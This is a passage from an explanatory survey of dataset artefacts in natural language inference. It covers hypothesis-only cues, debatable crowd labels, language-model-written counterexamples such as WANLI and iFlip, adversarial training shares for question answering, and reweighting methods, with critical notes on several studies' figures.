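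Namjoo and colleagues ran the same classifier on 13 other datasets and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. The classifier scored 0.715 on TruthfulQA and 0.973 on HaluEval QA, a test for made-up answers in which false answers average 11.2 words and true ones 2.3. HaluBench has the same flaw because 10,000 of its 14,900 examples come from HaluEval QA. The classifier scored 0.641 on MultiNLI, 0.591 on SNLI and less than 0.58 on ANLI, so ANLI's writers left less of this kind of cue.

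Namjoo and colleagues cleaned TruthfulQA by repeatedly removing the pair that contributed most to the pattern, then restoring any pairs that did not strengthen it. This left 476 pairs and an AUC of 0.528. They targeted only their six features, so other cues may remain.

### Debatable labels

Some of the remaining errors are on examples with doubtful labels. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MultiNLI examples where Llama 3.1 405B's answer differed from the official label, and found some room for interpretation in every one. In one, the premise is "you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The official label is contradiction, but the model answered "neutral", as did 31 of 100 people.

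Those 100 judgements come from ChaosNLI, the heavily labelled SNLI and MultiNLI examples on which Li and Michael had tested their models. Replacing each official label with the most common judgement changed 32% of the MultiNLI labels and 25% of the SNLI labels. This raised Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy from 64.0% to 69.7% on MultiNLI and from 64.6% to 67.3% on SNLI, so most of its errors remained. Models do much worse on these examples than on the full datasets, so doubtful labels are probably less common elsewhere in those datasets.

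The most popular label is an imperfect standard. When people split 60 to 40, a person picked at random matches the majority only 60% of the time. A model that scores 70% on such examples may agree with the majority more often than most people do, and pushing it towards 100% would mean teaching it to predict which label most people choose.

Comparing the model's probabilities with the spread of human answers avoids this problem. Madaan and colleagues found that larger models came closer to the human spread, but that the answers of two groups of people were still much more alike than those of any model and people. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hull and colleagues, 2026), seven open models answered the ChaosNLI examples before and after writing out their reasoning. Reasoning brought the probabilities of six of the seven slightly closer to the human spread. It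 raised accuracy for all seven on SNLI but lowered it for five on MultiNLI. The drop on MultiNLI may be related to Grok 4.7's surprisingly low score there, since a model that reasons strictly could reject labels that crowdworkers chose by intuition.

Chen and colleagues then gave each model reasoning written by the others. On MultiNLI, the reasoning text explained over 99% of the variation in accuracy, but only about 9% of the variation in how closely the probabilities matched people's answers. The closeness of that match depended mostly on which model gave the answer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) reports that asking models to state the spread of opinion directly works better than counting their answers over repeated runs, though counting predicts the majority label better.

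ChaosNLI has no ANLI examples, so the ceiling on ANLI accuracy is uncertain. An expert disputed only 2% to 3% of the labels in ANLI's development sets. If the test sets are similar, wrong labels explain little of the 22% that Grok 4.7 misses. Debatable labels could explain more, because an expert may accept a label that many other readers would not choose.

### Fine-tuned and prompted models

A model fine-tuned on one dataset learns that dataset's cues. After training on MultiNLI, the BERT model of Min and colleagues answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS examples. Changing the training data can reduce the problem. *UNMASK* raised HANS accuracy by up to 12.6 points by retraining on groups of examples balanced for the cues its method had found.

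Prompted models instead have habits learned in pretraining. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 648 pairs of unfinished sentences that differed only in a negation. For example, a model might complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". The models preferred the right answer in 92% to 97% of the positive sentences but in only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, where chance is 50%. They gave "not" too little weight, whereas a model trained on SNLI can give it too much as a sign of contradiction.

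Adding the negation shifted the models' odds towards the right answer in at least 95% of pairs, but usually not far enough. Zhou and colleagues traced the errors to the later layers' attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. During pretraining, these layers had learned to promote words that often occur together, such as "fly" and "bird". Disabling attention there raised accuracy on negated sentences to between 64% and 69%. The models the researchers studied most closely have only 7 and 8 billion parameters and were completing sentences, so larger models that follow instructions may behave differently.

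The newly written items show that prompted models can still benefit from NLI cues. The models may have seen MultiNLI's training data, or the cues may partly reflect how people use language in general. A few examples in the prompt don't have the same effect as retraining. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* reports that training RoBERTa on text without nouns raised its accuracy on such text from 72.8% to 77.7%. Five noun-free examples in a prompt gave the OLMo 3 models no consistent advantage over five ordinary ones. Perez and colleagues gained 2 to 7 points by putting ANLI examples in the prompt, but they did not compare them with ordinary NLI examples, so the gains may come from showing the model what the task is.

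## Counterexamples written by language models

Human editors tend to make the same few kinds of change, and an adversarial example can cost twice as much as an ordinary one. Language models write faster and more cheaply, so researchers have tried using them to write the examples instead. Some projects also use models to check the labels, so no person sees most of the examples.

### A model writes and people label

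Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, divided the work between crowdworkers and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. They argued that people judge examples reliably but fall back on a few patterns when they have to write thousands. They started from MultiNLI and a RoBERTa-large model trained on it, and went through these steps:

1. **Find uncertain examples.** For each MultiNLI example, they tracked the probability that the model gave to the correct label after each pass through the training data. They took the quarter of examples whose probability varied most.
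2. **Group them by pattern.** For each of these examples, they found the four with the same label that were closest to it in the model's internal representation. Such neighbours tended to require similar reasoning, even when their words and topics differed.
3. **Write new ones.** GPT-3 received the five examples and continued the list with a new one. The researchers collected five continuations for each group.
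4. **Filter.** They removed copies and malformed pairs, then kept the half on which the model was least settled.
5. **Revise and label.** Two crowdworkers reviewed each remaining pair without seeing an intended label. They could label it as it was, revise it first or discard it.

In one MultiNLI pair, the premise is that each part has a 5 percent chance of being free of defects, and the hypothesis is that each part has a 95 percent chance of having a defect. From the group of examples that includes this pair, GPT-3 wrote the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied."

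The filter in step 4 has to work before anyone has labelled the new pairs. Liu and colleagues therefore ran each pair through the versions of the model saved during training, and calculated how much the probability of each label varied:

variability = the largest, over the three labels, of the standard deviation of that label's probability

The standard deviation is 0.24 if three saved versions give entailment probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and 0.02 if they give 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94. Earlier work had found fewer spurious correlations among examples with high variability. Many of these examples may be counterexamples already in the data, which a model takes longer to learn.

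The workers reviewed 118,724 pairs, of which 107,885 went into the dataset. Only 3.5% of these contain human revisions. In pilot studies, workers who revised freely often brought back familiar NLI artefacts, so workers were then instructed to make minimal changes.

### WANLI against MultiNLI and ANLI

Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on different datasets and compared its accuracy on tests that other researchers had built by other procedures. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The diagnostic set is a hand-made test of many linguistic phenomena, and the BIG-Bench set combines four small entailment tests.

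| Test | MultiNLI (393,000 pairs) | MultiNLI plus ANLI (556,000) | ANLI (163,000) | WANLI (103,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic set | 68.5 | 66.8 | 65.7 | 72.7 |
| HANS | 78.1 | 77.9 | 80.6 | 89.3 |
| BIG-Bench | 64.7 | 71.1 | 77.1 | 85.2 |
| ANLI | 32.4 | 53.8 | 55.2 | 41.1 |

A model trained on WANLI scored higher than one trained on MultiNLI on all eight outside tests, by 1.8 to 28.7 points, with about a quarter as much training data. It also scored higher than a model trained on ANLI on the three tests in the table that were new to both. Training on MultiNLI and WANLI together gave a lower score on HANS (82.0%) than training on WANLI alone, which suggests that MultiNLI's easy examples made the model rely more on word overlap.

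This is the strongest evidence against having people write to fool a model. GPT-3 was not told to fool anything, yet RoBERTa did better on other tests after training on its examples than on examples people wrote to fool a model. The result is weaker evidence against involving people at all, because people chose every label and had written the MultiNLI examples that GPT-3 imitated. Liu and colleagues could not afford to test the steps separately, so the benefit may come mainly from choosing uncertain examples to imitate, which human writers could also have done. RoBERTa-large both guided the selection and was the model they trained, which may have helped too.

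Training on WANLI raised accuracy on ANLI from chance to 41.1%, 14 points below training on ANLI's own data. Adding WANLI to ANLI's training set raised accuracy on ANLI only from 55.2% to 56.6%, but raised accuracy on HANS from 80.6% to 88.6%. Models seem to learn partly different things from the two datasets.

Only 15% of WANLI's examples are contradictions, because GPT-3 had trouble continuing a list of contradictory pairs. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6% on a balanced version of WANLI, compared with 49.6% on the same amount of MultiNLI data. But a premise-only classifier scored 42.9%, which shows that WANLI's premises also contain cues to the label. MultiNLI's premises can't contain such cues because each one appears with all three labels.

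Many of WANLI's labels are also debatable. The two workers' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.60, which implies that they chose the same label for roughly three quarters of the unrevised pairs. When they disagreed, Liu and colleagues picked one of the two labels at random. One such pair has the premise that violent crime has fallen "by almost half" and the hypothesis that it has not fallen by half.

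### When models get the crowdworkers' instructions

Each GPT-3 prompt included five real examples to imitate, which changed from group to group. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, tested what happens without that variety. They gave several models from 2023 the original SNLI instructions and a third of SNLI's training premises, so that each model did the same task as SNLI's crowdworkers.

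Language models repeated a smaller set of tricks far more often than people had. BERT, trained only on the hypotheses, scored between 86% and 96% on the datasets from GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, compared with 72% on SNLI. To contradict a premise, people had written that someone was asleep, while GPT-4 wrote that someone was swimming in a pool. That phrase occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set of 133,629 pairs that GPT-4 generated. If a third of the pairs are contradictions, more than a fifth of those may use the phrase.

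Some of the human habits also carried over to the models' hypotheses. A hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, higher than on SNLI itself. In a hand-checked sample, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels and 93% of SNLI's, so GPT-4's artefacts don't come from careless labelling. They agreed with 84% of Mistral's labels and 77% of PaLM 2's, with most of the errors among pairs labelled as entailment.

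The experiment shows that replacing crowdworkers with a language model doesn't solve the problem of shortcuts if the instructions stay the same. Using a single model also loses the variety that comes from many crowdworkers with different habits. Newer models may write more varied text, though, and anyone using such data to remove shortcuts would filter it first.

### Edited copies without human editors

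Models can also make the minimal edits. In December 2025, Román Jaimes automated premise editing, which in theory removes every cue in the hypothesis. He first found the two-word phrases most closely linked to each label in SNLI, such as "nobody is", and sampled examples that contain them. GPT-5 mini then rewrote each premise so that a different label applied. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", it changed the premise to put two boys on a trampoline indoors, which turned an entailment into a contradiction.

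GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the edits, and only those that both accepted were kept. This left 14,631 edited copies for training. Román Jaimes used them to further train an ELECTRA-Small model already trained on SNLI. The table gives percentages. As with contrast sets, the model is consistent on an example only if it labels both the original and its edited copy correctly.

| Further training | SNLI accuracy | Consistency on edited pairs |
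|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 63.5 |
| Originals and edited copies only | 84.1 | 81.0 |
| The same plus fresh SNLI examples each round | 88.4 | 81.0 |

The last row shows the method he calls dynamic balanced sampling. In each of three passes, the model was trained on all the edited pairs and an equal number of newly drawn SNLI examples. This prevented most of the loss on ordinary data without reducing consistency, and it would work equally well with human edits.

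The gain in consistency is harder to interpret, because the 468 test pairs came from the same pipeline as the training pairs. The edits produce only entailments and contradictions, so neutral examples make up a sixth of the test instead of a third. A model can improve its score partly by learning to answer "neutral" less often. Román Jaimes checked the test pairs by hand, but he didn't test the model on HANS, MultiNLI or human edits.

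For the label checks, the prompt told both judges to assume that the premise describes the scene completely, so that anything it doesn't mention doesn't exist. This assumption suits photo captions, but on a news article or a Wikipedia passage it would turn many neutral hypotheses into contradictions.

Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) compare human and machine edits directly in *iFlip*. In their method, a language model edits a text, a classifier labels the result, and the model tries again with feedback until the classifier gives the desired label. They trained one classifier on original examples alone and others on the originals plus edits by people or by OLMo 2 7B, a small open model. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a range for the different kinds of feedback. For NLI, it covers edits to the hypothesis.

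| Edits added to the training data | Film reviews | Reviews edited by people | SNLI | SNLI pairs edited by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 50.1 | 40.9 | 33.9 |
| By people | 92.7 | 91.3 | 58.4 | 57.0 |
| By OLMo 2 7B | 87.9–93.1 | 71.1–90.9 | 37.5–44.1 | 33.8–36.9 |

Wang and colleagues describe the gains from human edits as "marginally" stronger than those from machine edits. This is fair for the best results on reviews but not for NLI, where machine edits barely helped and human edits raised accuracy by 17 to 23 points. With edited premises, training on machine edits lowered accuracy on the human-edited pairs to between 27% and 33%, while training on human edits raised it to 51%. Models trained on human edits have an advantage on human-edited tests, but they also did better on ordinary SNLI pairs.

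A likely reason is that the classifier's prediction determined whether an edit counted as successful. If the classifier associates "not" with contradiction, a language model can change the prediction by inserting "not" where it doesn't affect the correct label. The example then enters the training data with a wrong label and reinforces the shortcut. In reviews, an edit usually has to replace several words of praise or blame, so edits that change the prediction more often change the meaning too. The NLI classifier was also weak, with 41% accuracy where chance is 33%, and a larger language model might have produced better edits.

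*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (January 2026) tested machine edits in several languages. It found that training on them made models less accurate on human-edited English NLI pairs but more accurate on Arabic, Hindi and Swahili ones. Machine edits may therefore be most useful where good data is scarce.

All these experiments trained small classifiers. *COFFEQA* (2026), a paper on question answering, notes that fine-tuning large language models on counterfactuals has received little attention, so it is unclear whether the results apply to these models.

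### Choosing which failures to train on

ANLI's writers decided for themselves which weaknesses to attack. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Fail On*, published in August, replaced both the writers and their judgement with models. They started with RoBERTa-base trained on SNLI and repeated this cycle:

1. Llama 4 Scout receives a premise, a target label and six similar examples, and writes hypotheses.
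2. RoBERTa labels them, and only the ones it gets wrong remain.
3. Three other language models label those, and a hypothesis survives only if all three agree with the target label.
4. A program groups the surviving failures by similarity. A group might contain mostly errors about negation, for example, or about numbers.
5. A small network chooses which groups to use, based on features such as their size and how badly RoBERTa does on them.
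6. RoBERTa trains on a mixture of original and chosen examples. The network then receives a reward for gains on a set of hard examples, minus penalties for losses on ordinary ones and for using more data.

Because the reward comes after retraining, the network can learn that retraining on some common failures helps little. The reported accuracy of RoBERTa-base rose from 88.5% to 92.6% on SNLI, from 75.04% to 80.95% on ANLI, and from 54.7% to 72.0% on MultiNLI. On ANLI, choosing groups at random gave 76.5%, and choosing those with the largest errors gave 78.5%.

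ANLI and MultiNLI were written by other procedures, which would make them suitable tests, but the starting scores that Kazoom and colleagues report are not believable. Their RoBERTa-base, trained on SNLI, starts at 55% on MultiNLI and 75% on ANLI. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the larger RoBERTa scored 32% on ANLI after training on MultiNLI and 55% after training on ANLI itself. Kazoom and colleagues' own results table also lists a much larger model, T5-XXL, which does better on MultiNLI (92%) than on ANLI (58%). They don't explain why their RoBERTa shows the reverse. They may have selected different ANLI examples or scored them differently, in which case the gain of six points can't be compared with any other result on ANLI.

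The results for the other baselines also differ between tables. RoBERTa-base trained on paraphrases scores 72.4% on ANLI in one table and 78.1% in another, so the new method's lead is either 8.6 or 2.8 points.

The claims for the selection step have a further problem. *VAULT* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), published a year earlier by most of the same researchers, reported the same scores as the later paper on all three datasets, both before and after training. Its summary describes a pipeline that retrieves, writes, checks and retrains, but doesn't mention grouping failures or learning which to choose. If that pipeline already reached 80.95%, the selection step didn't improve the score.

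No person checked the labels in this study, and the judges often disagreed. In one batch, Gemma 3 accepted the target label for 16,147 hypotheses. Qwen 3 rejected 42% of these, leaving 9,312, and Phi-4 accepted 6,438 of the remainder. Much of this disagreement probably comes from step 2, because keeping only a model's errors raises the share of wrong labels. Requiring all three judges to agree removes many of these mistakes, but not those that all three share, and it also removes the borderline cases on which people would differ.

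### How much adversarial data to add

In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, a small student project from January 2026, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh varied the share of adversarial examples in the training data. They used AddSent, a version of SQuAD in which each passage has an extra sentence that looks like an answer to the question but isn't. In a second series of experiments, they added examples of four other attacks: hedged paraphrases, wrong names, negated statements and misleading numbers.

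The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from ELECTRA-Small for four of the five shares they tried.

| Adversarial share | AddSent | SQuAD | AddSent, mixed attacks | SQuAD, mixed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 78.2 | | |
| 10% | 64.8 | 63.5 | 63.4 | 64.9 |
| 20% | 66.6 | 62.9 | 63.5 | 66.6 |
| 30% | 50.9 | 50.2 | 52.0 | 53.9 |
| 50% | 45.6 | 44.9 | 52.1 | 52.2 |

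At a share of 30%, the model did worse even on AddSent than it had without adversarial training. Mixing the attacks made the drop at high shares smaller but lowered the AddSent score at the best share by 3 points. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh conclude that the model was too small to learn both ordinary questions and so many adversarial ones.

The amount of data could also explain the pattern. Only 1,779 AddSent examples were available for training. If every training set used all of them, a set with 10% adversarial examples would have about 16,000 ordinary questions, and a set with 50% would have only 1,779. The four attacks added 715 adversarial examples, so the sets could include more ordinary questions too, which fits the recovery at 50%. The collapse may therefore have more to do with too few ordinary questions than with too many adversarial ones, but the paper doesn't give the size of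 each training set.

Training a larger version of ELECTRA with a 20% share raised its score from 68.9% to 88.4% on AddSent and from 85.5% to 90.0% on SQuAD. Mixing the attacks lowered both scores by about 2 points. AddSent's questions come from SQuAD's development set, which was also the ordinary test set, and the paper doesn't say how it kept training and test questions apart. Some of the improvement may therefore come from memorised answers.

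Kazoom and colleagues got their best results with four generated examples for every original, a share of 80%. The best shares in the two studies are very different, and there are doubts about both studies, so there is no general rule. Each project has to measure accuracy on ordinary data as it adds more generated examples.

### Reweighting instead of writing

Another option is to keep the dataset and change how much each example counts. In a product of experts, a method from 2019, a hypothesis-only model is trained first. The main model then learns while its probabilities are multiplied by those of the hypothesis-only model:

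combined probability of a label ∝ main model's probability × hypothesis-only model's probability

Suppose the hypothesis-only model gives "Nobody is sleeping" a 90% probability of being a contradiction. If the pair is a contradiction, the combined prediction is already good, so the main model learns little from the pair. If the pair is an entailment, the combined prediction is badly wrong, and the main model has to learn from the premise to correct it. At test time, the main model makes predictions alone.

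Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, applied a simpler version to SNLI in April. Each example gets a weight that depends on c, the highest probability that the hypothesis-only model gives to any label:

weight = 1 / (c^1.5 + a tiny constant)

An example with c = 0.38 gets a weight of about 4.3, and one with c = 0.91 gets about 1.15, before a rescaling that keeps the average at 1. The first therefore counts almost four times as much as the second. (The weights published in the paper differ by a factor of ten, which doesn't match the formula.)

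This version lacks the original method's most useful property. Since c is the highest probability whether or not the label it belongs to is correct, an entailed "Nobody is sleeping" loses as much weight as a contradicted one. This version reduces the weight of the rare counterexamples along with that of the examples that created the cue, so the weighted proportion of contradictions among hypotheses with "nobody" stays about the same.

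ELECTRA-Small's accuracy on SNLI fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%, and training took no longer than usual. It gave the same answer as the hypothesis-only model on 45.0% of test examples, down from 49.85%. Mathew treats this as a reduction in bias, though two good models will often agree because both are right. The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 45.8% in one place and 57.7% in others, and only the lower figure is arithmetically compatible with 45.0% agreement. At that accuracy, a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model 45.8% of the time, so agreement has fallen to about the right level, which is modest evidence for the method.

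On 150 SNLI examples that combine negation with high word overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six examples. Mathew also reports small gains on purpose-built tests, but no results on HANS or ANLI. Mathew labels the comparison of weighting strengths as simulated, so it isn't evidence that 1.5 is the best exponent.

Reweighting takes much less work than producing new examples, but it can only use examples already in the dataset. In SNLI's training set, every hypothesis containing "nobody is" is labeled a contradiction. Reweighting therefore can't provide an entailment example with that phrase, and a person or a language model has to write one.
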